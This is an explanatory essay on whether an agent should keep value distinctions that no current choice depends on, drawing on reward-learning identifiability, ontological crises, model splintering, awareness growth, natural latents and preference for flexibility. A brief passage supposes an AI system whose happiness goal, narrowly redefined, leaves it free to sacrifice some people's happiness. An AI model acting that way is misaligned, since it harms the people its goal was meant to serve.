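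In vitro fertilisation similarly made it possible for a child's genetic mother and birth mother to be different women. Crispina Calvert had had a hysterectomy but could still produce eggs, so she and her husband Mark agreed to pay Anna Johnson $10,000 to carry an embryo made from their egg and sperm. Johnson changed her mind and sought to keep the child. In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the California Supreme Court had to decide which woman was the child's "natural mother". According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), the court decided six to one that it was "she who intended to procreate the child", meaning Crispina Calvert. Justice Joyce Kennard dissented, arguing that no statute supported using intent to break the tie between the genetic mother and the birth mother, and that the court should have asked what was best for the child.

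Both cases show that new techniques do split old categories, with serious consequences, but they are weaker evidence for keeping idle distinctions. Nobody had written down separate values for a heartbeat and a working brain and then discarded them. People worked out their views when they needed them, as a defender of discarding would recommend.

But they did not find it easy. De Georgia notes in *History of brain death as death* that doctors around the world have widely accepted brain death but that many controversies about it remain unsettled. An agent that plans to work out its values again later should allow for this difficulty. The surrogacy case shows that keeping a distinction may not be enough. A lawyer with firm views about the separate importance of genes and birth would still not have had the majority's answer, which depended on a third factor, intention. Similarly, a steward who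 remembers the values of A and B will get little help from them if the new machine sorts plants by height.

### What behaviour reveals

The steward once knew what each kind was worth, but someone who has to learn the steward's values by watching may never find out. Reward learning, a part of machine learning, tries to infer a reward function from evidence such as an expert's behaviour or a person's choices between examples. Skalse and colleagues ask what unlimited evidence of this kind could establish. They group reward functions that would produce exactly the same evidence, so a learner can't tell the members of a group apart however much evidence it has. This does no harm if every member leads to the same answer in the learner's intended task.

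The size of each group of reward functions depends on the evidence. Suppose an expert sometimes makes mistakes, with smaller mistakes more likely than larger ones according to a known formula. Its behaviour in one environment then determines its reward function except for redistribution and potential shaping. Since neither affects the order of policies in that environment, the learner can safely act there on any reward function in the group. An expert that never makes mistakes reveals less, because its behaviour shows which actions are best but not how far the others fall short. Watching the steward handle mixed lots could show that a plant from a lot is worth 6, but would not reveal the separate values of 10 and 2.

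Asking the steward to compare particular outcomes would reveal more. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons between short sequences of events can determine the reward for every step possible in the environment, provided the person answering makes mistakes according to a known formula. Suppose A is worth 8 more than B, and the formula puts the odds of choosing A at e^(0.25 × 8), or about 7.4 to 1. The steward will then choose A about 88% of the time, and an observer can calculate the gap from that percentage. If the steward never made a mistake, the answer would always be A whether the gap was 8 or 0.8, so the observer would learn only which was better. These comparisons can reveal a distinction that no present action depends on, but someone has to think to ask for them.

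### When the environment changes

The last section mentioned that a reward function which fits the evidence from one environment can give an action any value at all in another. The proof needs only two equations. Suppose that lots were half A when the learner was watching and are three-quarters A now. Pick any number L, and look for values a and b that fit the old evidence and make a plant from a new lot worth L:

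0.5a + 0.5b = 6

0.75a + 0.25b = L

The solution is a = 2L − 6 and b = 18 − 2L. This gives the true values of 10 and 2 if L is 8, −6 and 18 if L is 0, and 194 and −182 if L is 100. Each pair averages 6, so it fits everything the learner has seen. There is a solution for every L because the two mixtures differ. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the environment changes in enough places, a reward function learned from behaviour in the old environment is essentially unconstrained in the new one.

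This result assumes that rewards can depend on what an action leads to. If they depended only on the state and the action, redistribution would be impossible and behaviour would reveal more. Researchers often assume this to simplify the mathematics, but it would be wrong for the steward, who cares which plant comes out of the lot.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove there is no guarantee that even a small change in the environment will do only a little damage. They illustrate this with an agent moving around a slippery grid. If the agent tries to go right, it moves one square right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way.

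Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and the averages for the other three directions also match. If the grid stops being slippery, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

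Skalse and Abate's theorem covers much smaller changes. They measure how much two reward functions disagree about the order of policies, from 0 for the same order to 1 for the largest possible disagreement. For any expert behaviour, some of the reward functions that fit it have a disagreement arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment, even if the probabilities have shifted only slightly and in a single state.

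This result describes the worst case, which can be far-fetched. If the new lots were 51% A instead of 50%, A would have to be worth 4,706 and B −4,694 to fit the old evidence and still make a new plant worth 100. Anyone who knows that no plant is worth anything like that much can rule out those values. The more the new mixture differs from the old one, the less extreme such values need to be, and a sorter that delivers pure A changes the mixture as much as possible.

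A change in how the agent weighs the future can also make a hidden difference affect its choices, without any new action. Suppose a reward function gives 90 for reaching a landmark and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. An agent that multiplies each later reward by 0.9 gets 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0 from the visit, so the two amounts don't affect its choices. If the factor drops to 0.8, the visit is worth 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10, which may be enough to justify a detour.

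### Learning from a second environment

The learner can work out both values by watching the steward deal with lots of different mixes. Half-and-half lots give 0.5a + 0.5b = 6, and lots that are three-quarters A give 0.75a + 0.25b = 8. Only a = 10 and b = 2 satisfy both equations.

The second environment has to differ enough from the first, because real measurements are never exact. Suppose the learner overestimates the value of a plant from the second lot by 0.05. It will conclude that A is worth 10.1 with a three-quarters mixture, and 12.5 with a mixture of 51%.

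*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the environments for demonstrations when an expert's time is limited. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Its method cycles through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward function, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn a reward function that transferred equally well. But more demonstrations cannot correct an error in a part of the reward function that none of the available environments tests.

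*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some of the reward function undetermined, and it compares different kinds of feedback. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible reward functions the most, since each one implies that the expert preferred what it did to all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between pairs of examples narrowed them more than demonstrations did. The paper's method first chooses a varied set of environments, then the useful feedback that takes the least effort to give within each. This led to better decisions in new environments than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly.

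A second environment helps only if somebody still has the original values and can act on them. A learner could recover the 10 and the 2 by watching the steward who kept them, but it would learn 6 and 6 from the compressed steward.

### Values that nobody has tested

So far the stored 10 and 2 have been assumed correct, but if no choice has ever depended on them, it is unclear how anyone would know. This problem arises in practice in reward learning. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) points out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the evidence and then act as if it were the true one. Such a method could store 2 and 10 just as easily as 10 and 2.

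Storing a wrong distinction can be worse than storing none. Suppose the steward has stored 10 for A and 2 for B, but the correct values are reversed. The steward pays for sorting and ends up with 2 − 3 = −1 instead of 6, a loss of 7. The compressed steward turns the sorter down and loses nothing, and is also right to accept the trader's B plants, which are worth 10 + 1 = 11.

This is a good objection to trusting untested values, but the steward can keep the distinction without trusting it completely. Suppose the steward is 80% sure that A is worth 10 and B is worth 2, and thinks that otherwise the values are reversed. On average, A is worth 8.4 and B 3.6. Sorted plants are then worth 5.4 and the trader's offer 4.6, both less than 6, so the steward declines both. The compressed steward also declines the sorter but accepts the trader's offer, and loses 1.4 per plant on average.

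How sure the steward needs to be that A is the better kind depends on the offer. Paying for sorting makes sense only above 87.5%, but the trader's offer becomes a bad one at 62.5%. At 50%, both kinds are worth 6 on average, so the uncertain steward makes the same choices as the compressed one. But the uncertain steward still knows that one kind is much better than the other, and so has a reason to find out which before signing anything.

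This reply requires the steward to have a basis for the 80%. If nothing has ever tested the values, the probability may be as arbitrary as the values were.

### Choosing among all the values that fit

Lazzati and Metelli's own method does without probabilities. It keeps the whole set of reward functions that fit the evidence, which they call the feasible set. For each choice x that the learner could make, it works out the loss under every reward function r in the set and takes the largest. The learner then makes the choice for which this largest loss is smallest:

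choose x to minimise the maximum of Loss(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

The method also gives the size of that loss. If the loss is too large, the learner should collect more evidence or accept that it has no useful guarantee.

In the paper's example, a simulated person called Alice travels along a three-lane road for five steps and meets balls, squares and triangles, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values. From one demonstration and five comparisons, it has to estimate how much better Alice would find it to keep steering right than to keep steering left. The true answer is 0.39, but the reward functions that fit the evidence give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the evidence doesn't establish which of the two she prefers. The method gives the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum possible error of 0.82. A learner that picked one of these reward functions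 arbitrarily could be wrong by up to 1.64, twice as much.

The same rule can guide the steward's decisions if loss is measured as how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Suppose the steward remembers only that the two kinds average 6 and that no plant is worth less than 0. A could then be worth anything from 0 to 12, and B would be worth 12 minus that amount. The steward could lose as much as 5 by accepting the trader's offer, if B is worthless, and as much as 7 by refusing it, if B is worth 12. Under the rule, the steward should therefore accept, and loses 3 per plant, as the compressed steward did.

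If the steward also remembers that A is at least as good as B, then B can be worth at most 6. Refusing the offer can therefore lose the steward no more than 1, while accepting it could still lose 5, so the steward refuses. This decision requires remembering only which kind is better, without figures for either. That isn't enough to settle whether to pay for sorting, because ordering it and declining it could each lose the steward up to 3.

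The method needs a limit on what the values could be. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1. Without a limit, the feasible set would include pairs such as 194 and −182 and others more extreme, so every choice could turn out to be disastrous. The steward should store the range of possible values, because the choice that was safest for the trader's offer may not be safest for the next one.

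## When the world model is refined

The sorting machine gave the steward a new action but did not change the steward's world model. When an agent adopts a new world model, the states themselves change, and it needs values for states that its utility function does not cover. It has to derive those values from the ones it has kept, so it cannot draw on any value distinctions it discarded earlier.

### De Blanc's method, step by step

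De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to some state, and the agent receives an observation. A model is therefore a table of transition probabilities for each action, plus a table of how likely each observation is in each state. The possible actions and observations stay the same when the agent changes models, which gives the method something to compare:

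1. Choose a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be probabilistic, sending a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. Choose a second map that goes from old states to new ones.
2. Test the maps by prediction. Translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict what an action will do, and translate the result back. This should come close to what the new model predicts directly. Run the same test in the other direction, and check that matched states lead to similar observations.
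3. Add up the errors for all the actions and observations, and search for the pair of maps with the smallest total. De Blanc measures each error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.
4. Give each new state s the average of the old values, weighted by the map:

U′(s) = φ(o₁ | s) · U(o₁) + φ(o₂ | s) · U(o₂) + …

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten searches with random starting points matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It mapped the new middle square to the old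 second and third squares with a probability of about a half each. The right end kept its value of 1 and the other squares got 0, as one would hope.

Suppose the agent had instead valued the four old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The same map would give the five new squares values of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. But if the agent had already given both middle squares a value of 1.5, the new squares would get 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The map would still match the right squares, but the two old middle squares would no longer have different values to transfer.

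### Why no translation restores a discarded value

This holds for any map. Suppose the old utility function gives A and B the same value m. Take a new state s, which the map sends to A with probability α and to B with probability β, and let R be what all the other old states contribute. Then

U′(s) = α·m + β·m + R = (α + β)·m + R.

A new state's value depends on α and β only through their total, so two new states that differ only in how they divide this total between A and B must get the same value. If the map is exact, α and β are each 0 or 1, and every new state that corresponds to either A or B gets the value m. The proof does not depend on how the agent found the map, so more computing power or a better match would not recover the distinction between the values of A and B.

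Suppose a botanist persuades the steward that the plants in the lots belong to three species. The steward would have called every plant of the first species an A, every plant of the second a B, and a plant of the third an A 70% of the time and a B otherwise. A steward who kept the original values would value the three species at 10, 2 and (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 2) = 7.6. A steward who compressed the values would value all three at 6.

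A method other than averaging could give different values to states from the same old cell. In the corridor, it could smooth 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3 into a steady rise of 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. This is quite close to right for an agent whose original values were 0, 1, 2 and 3. But merging would also turn another agent's values of 0, 2, 1 and 3 into 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and smoothing would then give that agent the same five numbers, which put its middle squares in the wrong order.

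Any method that uses only the compressed utility function and the two models has the same inputs for both agents, so it must give both the same answer, which can be right for at most one of them. A method can do better only with further evidence about the original values, such as an old record or answers from someone who still holds them.

Old values can carry over exactly to a refined world model and still be too coarse. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats a world model as a set of numerical features for describing events. A linear translation from a new set to an old one exists if every old feature is a weighted sum of new ones. If the steward used to count plants and now counts A's and B's separately, the old count is the sum of the two new counts, so a value of 6 per plant becomes 6 per A and 6 per B. A steward who had never thought about the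 two kinds would then have the same values as one who had compared them and found them equally good. If the steward instead went from two counts to a single total, there would be no translation, because a total does not determine how many plants are A's.

### When features come apart

A distinction can also have no effect on present decisions because the two features it separates have always occurred together. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when one such feature appears without the other and a label that covered both no longer fits well.

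Happiness is the main example in *Reward splintering for AI design*. The word covers a feeling, a tendency to smile, a willingness to say one is happy, and much else. Someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever. If the word is only a description, one can extend or divide it however is most useful. The choice matters more if the word also defines an AI system's goal. If the goal is to increase happiness, deciding that people who cannot form new memories are not truly happy would leave the system free to sacrifice their happiness to other ends.

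The essay distinguishes a reward that the system can carry over to a new model from one that breaks. In one example, an AI system talks to people, who afterwards click a button to report whether they were happy with the conversation. The system gets a reward for clicks on "happy". When it learns to recognise people who arrive in a good mood, it can predict the clicks better, but it has no reason to doubt what the reward is for.

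Next the system learns to recognise smiles. It finds in its old data that people almost always smiled when they clicked "happy" and rarely smiled otherwise. The reward might have been for smiles all along, but this makes no difference yet, since whatever produces one also produces the other. Later the system meets people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random. Pursuing clicks now leads to different behaviour from pursuing smiles, so the reward has splintered and the distinction affects what the system should do.

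The essay proposes a measure of how far this has gone. List the reward functions R₁, R₂, … that fit the old data, and give them weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1, with more weight for those that are simpler and fit better. Let V(R) be the most the system could expect to earn if it pursued R alone. The measure compares pursuing each reward separately with pursuing the weighted mixture:

splintering = w₁·V(R₁) + w₂·V(R₂) + … − V(w₁·R₁ + w₂·R₂ + …)

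Suppose clicks and smiles have equal weight. If one policy earns the maximum of 1 on both, the measure is 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose the best policy for clicks earns 1 in clicks and 0.2 in smiles, the best policy for smiles does the reverse, and a compromise earns 0.7 on each. The compromise is best for the mixture, and the measure is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A zero means a single policy is best for every candidate. This is a weaker condition than idleness, because the second-best policy could still differ between candidates.

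If the measure is high, the system should act cautiously or ask people what they meant. But it can calculate the measure only if it still has more than one candidate. A system that had kept only the formula "reward equals clicks" and deleted its old examples could not discover that smiles fit those examples equally well, so the measure would stay at zero and the system would never ask.

A finer model can also merge separate values. In the essay's example, an AI system works as both a police officer and a social worker. Its training rewards it for enforcing the law in some cases and for making people happy in others, but never includes a case where it has to choose between them. When such a case arises, the system might notice that its designers approved of both kinds of behaviour, and use their approval as a more general reward that still applies when the two conflict.

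### Refinement and expansion

Philosophers and economists call the same kind of change awareness growth, which means coming to consider possibilities that were absent from one's world model. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) illustrates two forms of it with a tenant who is thinking of buying a flat because the rent might go up. The tenant then realises that the landlord might sell, which would make the flat unavailable at any rent. This is an expansion, because the new possibility is inconsistent with all the old ones. Later the tenant hears that interest rates might rise, which would affect the cost of buying. This is a refinement, because it divides the old possibilities into finer ones.

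De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is refinement. On this view, even the tenant's first discovery splits an old possibility, a catch-all meaning "none of the above". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that agents can make sense of a proposition that covers every possibility they haven't thought of, but they allow a more modest catch-all for agents who suspect they have overlooked something.

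The best-known rule for revising probabilities after awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013 and the philosopher Richard Bradley later defended in a more general form. If A and B exclude each other and both had positive probability, their relative probability should stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P⁺ is the agent's probability after its awareness has grown.

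The rule keeps averages like the steward's 6 usable. Suppose the steward realises that some plants in the lots might belong to a third kind, C, and gives each plant a 0.2 probability of being a C. A and B were equally likely before and must stay equally likely, so each gets 0.4. If a C plant is worth c, a plant from a lot is now worth (0.4 × 10) + (0.4 × 2) + 0.2c = 4.8 + 0.2c. A steward who kept only the average gets the same answer, because 0.8 × 6 is also 4.8.

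The rule does not determine whether C should get 0.2 or some other probability. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and proposes a further assumption to narrow them down.

The rule also has counterexamples. In one from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you had not thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This makes an affair less likely relative to their being just good friends. Awareness of a new possibility can therefore be evidence about old ones. If the steward hears of a beetle that eats only A seedlings, and concludes that only a quarter of the plants in a lot are A's, a plant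 is worth (0.25 × 10) + (0.75 × 2) = 4, but the compressed steward cannot revise the old value of 6.

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Anna Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of Bradley's general version gives the right results. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing the problem into two steps. The agent's set of possibilities changes first, and only then can one ask how its old beliefs should extend to the new set. De Blanc's method follows a similar order, matching the two models before assigning any values.

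### What happens to utilities after a split

Reverse Bayesianism covers probabilities. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, adds a rule for utilities. Dietrich generalises Savage's theory to agents whose lists of states and outcomes change, and proves that six conditions on such an agent's preferences hold if and only if it maximises expected utility and revises its numbers by three rules:

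- The utilities of unaffected outcomes may change only by a change of scale, u′ = k·u + c with k above 0.
- The probabilities of unaffected events all change by the same factor.
- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have objective probabilities that never change.

The utility rule constrains an agent's values once three outcomes are unaffected, because it then fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between their values. Dietrich describes an agent that can break this rule. The outcomes are ranges of numbers between 0 and 100, and the agent values each range by its place in the order. With four equal ranges, the lowest is worth 1, the third 3 and the highest 4. If the agent splits the second range in two, the ranges above it move up a place and are worth 4 and 5. The gaps between the three unaffected ranges change from 2 and 1 to 3 and 1, so the agent now values those ranges differently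 relative to one another.

The rule does not cover the parts of an outcome that has just been split. Suppose the steward values getting no plant at 0, a bag of compost at 5, a plant from a lot at 6, and a mended greenhouse pane at 50. When the steward splits the plant outcome into an A plant and a B plant, the other three outcomes keep their values, apart from a possible change of scale. The two plants could be worth 10 and 2, in either order. The theorem even allows 20 and 15, although both exceed the original 6.

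Ruling out such cases requires a further condition, which Dietrich calls classicality. Under this condition, the value of a coarse outcome is a weighted average of the values of its parts, as in Jeffrey's theory. Dietrich is cautious about it, because it is hard to see how an agent could value an outcome by averaging over parts it has never thought of. The condition is more natural for the steward, who once knew the parts. But with half-and-half lots it implies only that the two values average 6, which the steward already knew.

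An agent that expects its awareness to grow can say a little more. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, consider someone deciding whether to have a child, who suspects that parenthood involves experiences they cannot yet describe. They suggest asking how a version of oneself who was more aware, but otherwise the same, would value the outcome. If the person can imagine several answers, the present value should be their average, weighted by how likely each one is. (This assumes that the person does not expect the probabilities of events to change as well.)

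A steward who thinks a better understanding of plants is equally likely to raise a lot's value to 8 or lower it to 4 should therefore value the lot at 6 now, the same as a steward who is certain of the 6. The stored number doesn't show which steward has reason to learn more.

### Distinctions with no counterpart

A defender of discarding can reply that the new model may not contain the old distinction. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, much as sound travels through air. On that view, an object could be at rest in the ether or moving through it. Special relativity has no ether and no absolute rest. An agent might have valued an instrument at 10 if it was at rest in the ether and at 2 if it was moving. If the best map sends every new state to these two old ones with equal probability, every new state is worth 6. The agent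 could have merged the two values decades earlier and ended up in the same position.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise because an agent is part of the world it reasons about, counts cases like this as ontological crises. But it argues that an agent much smaller than the world needs high-level models that include things like tables and chairs, alongside more detailed ones. People have not had to stop caring about tables, even though tables don't appear in fundamental physics either. An agent should therefore look for a counterpart to an old distinction at every level of its new model before discarding it. The survey also warns that models at different levels don't match perfectly and may contradict one another.

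De Blanc's method also has trouble with distinctions of this kind because it matches states by their behaviour and ignores their names. Suppose A and B plants look the same and respond in the same way to everything the steward does. Then for any map there is another that swaps A and B throughout and fits equally well. The search could assign the 10 to the plants that the steward used to call B, or it could mix the two and give both kinds 6. The steward therefore needs some way of recognising an A plant in the new model, as well as the two numbers. If A has white flowers and B has yellow ones, the method can use that difference in the observations.

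The ether example shows that an agent can keep a distinction that turns out to have no use. That is a reason to discard a particular distinction only if the agent can tell beforehand that it will disappear, and a physicist in 1850 had little reason to expect this of the distinction between rest and motion relative to the ether. When a distinction does have a counterpart in the refined model, only an agent that kept its values can translate them.

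### Which concepts are sure to carry over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain the observations with different hidden variables. Each variable must account for the whole connection between the two sets, so that anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation, and they ask when Alice can calculate her variable from whatever variable Bob uses.

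She can be sure if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning someone could work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

The proof uses the fact that Bob's variable must carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice's variable can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂ alone, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ itself as his variable, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from seeing it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her variable must be calculable from X₁. By the same argument, it must also be calculable from X₂.

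In a gas that has reached equilibrium, for example, any moderately large part gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one part reveals almost nothing about a distant one. De Blanc's agent with the temperature goal can therefore recover the temperature from quantum physics, at least approximately, if quantum physics agrees with classical physics about such observations and explains how they are connected.

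Most real examples are approximate like this, and the theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell work through one in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

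Some sets of observations have no natural latent, even approximately. Two sets have an exact one only if some quantity can be worked out with certainty from either set and accounts for all of the correlation between them. For example, the heights of two plants may be correlated because the plants share a patch of soil, but they may have no exact natural latent, since neither height is enough to determine exactly how good the soil is.

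Suppose a flower bed contains either only A plants or only B plants, the steward's two kinds. Either half of the bed is enough to tell which kind it contains. If the kind also explains everything the two halves have in common, it is a natural latent. If a botanist with a very different theory predicted and explained the same observations, the steward could work out the kind from a variable in that theory.

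People also value distinctions that do not meet these conditions. Someone may care deeply whether a ring is the one from their wedding or a perfect copy. Neither half of the ring shows which it is, so redundancy fails and a new model of metals and gems need not contain the difference. Photographs and guests' memories might work better as the two sets of observations, but only while they last. When a distinction fails the conditions, nobody can guarantee that every model making the same predictions will include it, though a particular new model may happen to.

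The theorem carries over concepts but not the values attached to them. If the difference between A and B is a natural latent, the compressed steward can recover it from the botanist's theory but will still value both kinds at 6. To avoid this, the steward needs to have kept the two original values, 10 and 2, and a record of which belongs to which kind. The new theory can supply the difference itself. The owner of the ring also has to keep a record of which ring it is.

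## When reflection changes the values

The steward may come to value the plants differently even if the available actions and the facts stay the same. Another year in the garden, or a long talk with the people who visit it, might convince the steward that kind B is better than kind A after all. The steward can't predict the result of further reflection, but may well know that it could change these values, and may have to sign contracts before it does.

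### Choosing a menu in advance

Economists study this problem by asking how people choose between menus, where a menu is a set of options from which someone will pick one later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, imagine someone who must choose now the menu for a dinner several months away. If this person knew they would want fish that night, a menu of fish and pie would be no better than a menu of fish alone. But many people would rather have both dishes on the menu than only one, which makes sense if they don't know what they will want.

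Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose someone can rank all menus, and never thinks a menu worse for having more on it. Suppose also that if certain dishes add nothing to a short menu, they add nothing to a longer menu that includes it. This person then acts as if they had a set of possible future utility functions U₁, U₂, … and did not know which of them they would end up with. If the functions have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, a menu x is worth

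V(x) = p₁ · max U₁(b) + p₂ · max U₂(b) + …,

where each maximum is the value of the best item b on the menu under that function.

A steward thinks two future utility functions are equally likely. Under U₁, an A plant is worth 10 and a B plant 2, and under U₂ these values are swapped.

| Menu | Best item under U₁ | Best item under U₂ | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B only | 2 | 10 | 6 |
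| A or B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Today this steward values the two kinds equally, at 6 each, but would give up up to 4 to be able to choose between them later. A steward who had recorded only the two 6s would value the third menu at 6 and so would give up nothing to have it.

If every possible future utility function gave A and B the same value, adding B to a menu that already had A would never help, so the steward could merge the two kinds permanently. A distinction is therefore worth keeping only if at least one possible future utility function gives the two kinds different values. The steward also needs a menu that offers a choice between them, which a supplier of mixed lots doesn't provide.

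### Finding out which utility functions are possible

To apply the test, one has to know which future utility functions are possible, and choices between Kreps's menus do not settle that. Dekel and colleagues show this with someone who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Say the dishes are soup, fish and pie. One set of three utility functions explains the preference by giving a different dish 2 in each function and the other two dishes 1. A second set explains it equally well:

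| | Soup | Fish | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second function | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Third function | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If we score each menu by adding up its best value under each of the three functions, menus of one, two and three dishes score 4, 5 and 6 with the first set of functions and 3, 5 and 6 with the second. But no function in the first set distinguishes between the second- and third-best dishes, while every function in the second set does.

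Dekel and colleagues solve the problem by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose a menu offers soup or a coin toss between fish and pie, and the kitchen adds a coin toss between soup and fish. The addition leaves the menu's value at 5 under the first set of functions but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the second, because someone who likes fish best and pie least now has something better to order. Anyone who would pay for the addition must therefore have functions like those in the second set. More generally, they prove that a person's choices between menus of lotteries determine the set of possible utility functions, so long as each function obeys expected utility theory and the person sees no value in being allowed to randomise between items on a menu.

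Their theorem leaves out any function that makes no difference. A function belongs in the set only if the person ranks some pair of menus unequally even though, according to every other function, the best items on the two menus are equally good. This condition resembles the definition of a live distinction, but it covers every menu one could write down, so a function may qualify because of a menu that nobody will ever offer.

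Menu choices do not reveal the probabilities, because the formula uses only the product of a function's probability and its values. A weight of 0.5 on the values 10 and 2 contributes the same to every menu as a weight of 0.25 on 20 and 4. Sadowski and Krishna (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, do identify a person's beliefs about future tastes, using a model in which those beliefs develop over time and a stronger preference for flexibility goes with more spread-out beliefs. For example, if the steward's possible pairs of values were 7 and 5 or 5 and 7, each kind would still be worth 6 today, but a choice between them would be worth 7 instead of 10.

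All these results describe how an agent acts and leave open whether it has a list of utility functions in its head. Dekel and colleagues deliberately take no position on this. They had in mind agents who know their picture of the world is incomplete and can't say what might happen, but can think about how good or bad it might be. A steward could prefer flexible contracts out of habit, without ever thinking about pollinators or scent.

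Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, object that Kreps's theory also fits someone who just likes long menus, whatever is on them, and that it doesn't connect the possible utility functions to what the person later chooses. They start from an agent that can rank two future options only when all its possible utility functions agree on the ranking. They also require consistency over time, meaning that an agent willing to give up an option now must not choose it later.

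Under this rule the steward can cross off a plant worth 1 under both U₁ and U₂. A plant worth 7 under both is harder to decide about. After the steward finishes reflecting, either A or B will be worth 10, so the plant worth 7 will never be the best. But a steward who has to choose before then should take it, since A and B are worth only 6 on average. Kraus and Sagi keep such options on the list because they allow the agent's later ranking to be a mixture of the possible utility functions.

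### Splitting an act

London and Mohseni ask whether reflection is worth doing at all. The act they start from is the best one open to an agent that has not yet noticed the different ways of carrying it out. Call the act X. On reflection the agent splits it into two finer acts, X₁ and X₂, and finds that they are worth u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability that doing X without further thought would have meant doing X₁. Before reflecting, the agent doesn't know any of these three numbers, but it has beliefs about them, which have to satisfy three conditions:

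1. Today's value is the expected value after reflection: U(X) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].
2. There is some chance that u₁ and u₂ differ.
3. q is neither 0 nor 1.

London and Mohseni call the first condition the Refinement Reflection Principle. It rules out valuing an act at 6 while expecting to conclude, on average, that it is worth 8. They prove that when all three conditions hold, the agent's best act after reflection has a strictly higher expected value than its best act before.

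The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers is greater than any average that gives weight to both. So max(u₁, u₂) is greater than q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂ when u₁ and u₂ differ, and equal to it otherwise. After reflecting, the agent can choose whichever finer act turns out better, so it can expect to do at least as well as the expected value of the left side. The expected value of the right side is U(X), the best it could do before reflecting.

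Suppose someone's best plan for Saturday is to go to the coast, which they value at 7, but they have not considered what to do there. On reflection, they are equally likely to find that a cliff walk is worth 9 and the beach 5, or that both are worth 7. They would take the walk in the first case and get 7 either way in the second, so reflection raises the expected value of their Saturday from 7 to 8 by letting them avoid the beach if it is worse. Splitting an inferior plan may not raise the expected value. If staying at home is worth 3, and reflection splits it into gardening at 4 and cleaning at 2, the person still goes to the coast.

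London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, refining one's values and then maximising. They recommend treating a utility function as a provisional hypothesis, because an agent that maximises a coarse utility function directly does worse in expectation than an agent that refines it first. Their theorem assumes that reflection uses no time or other resources.

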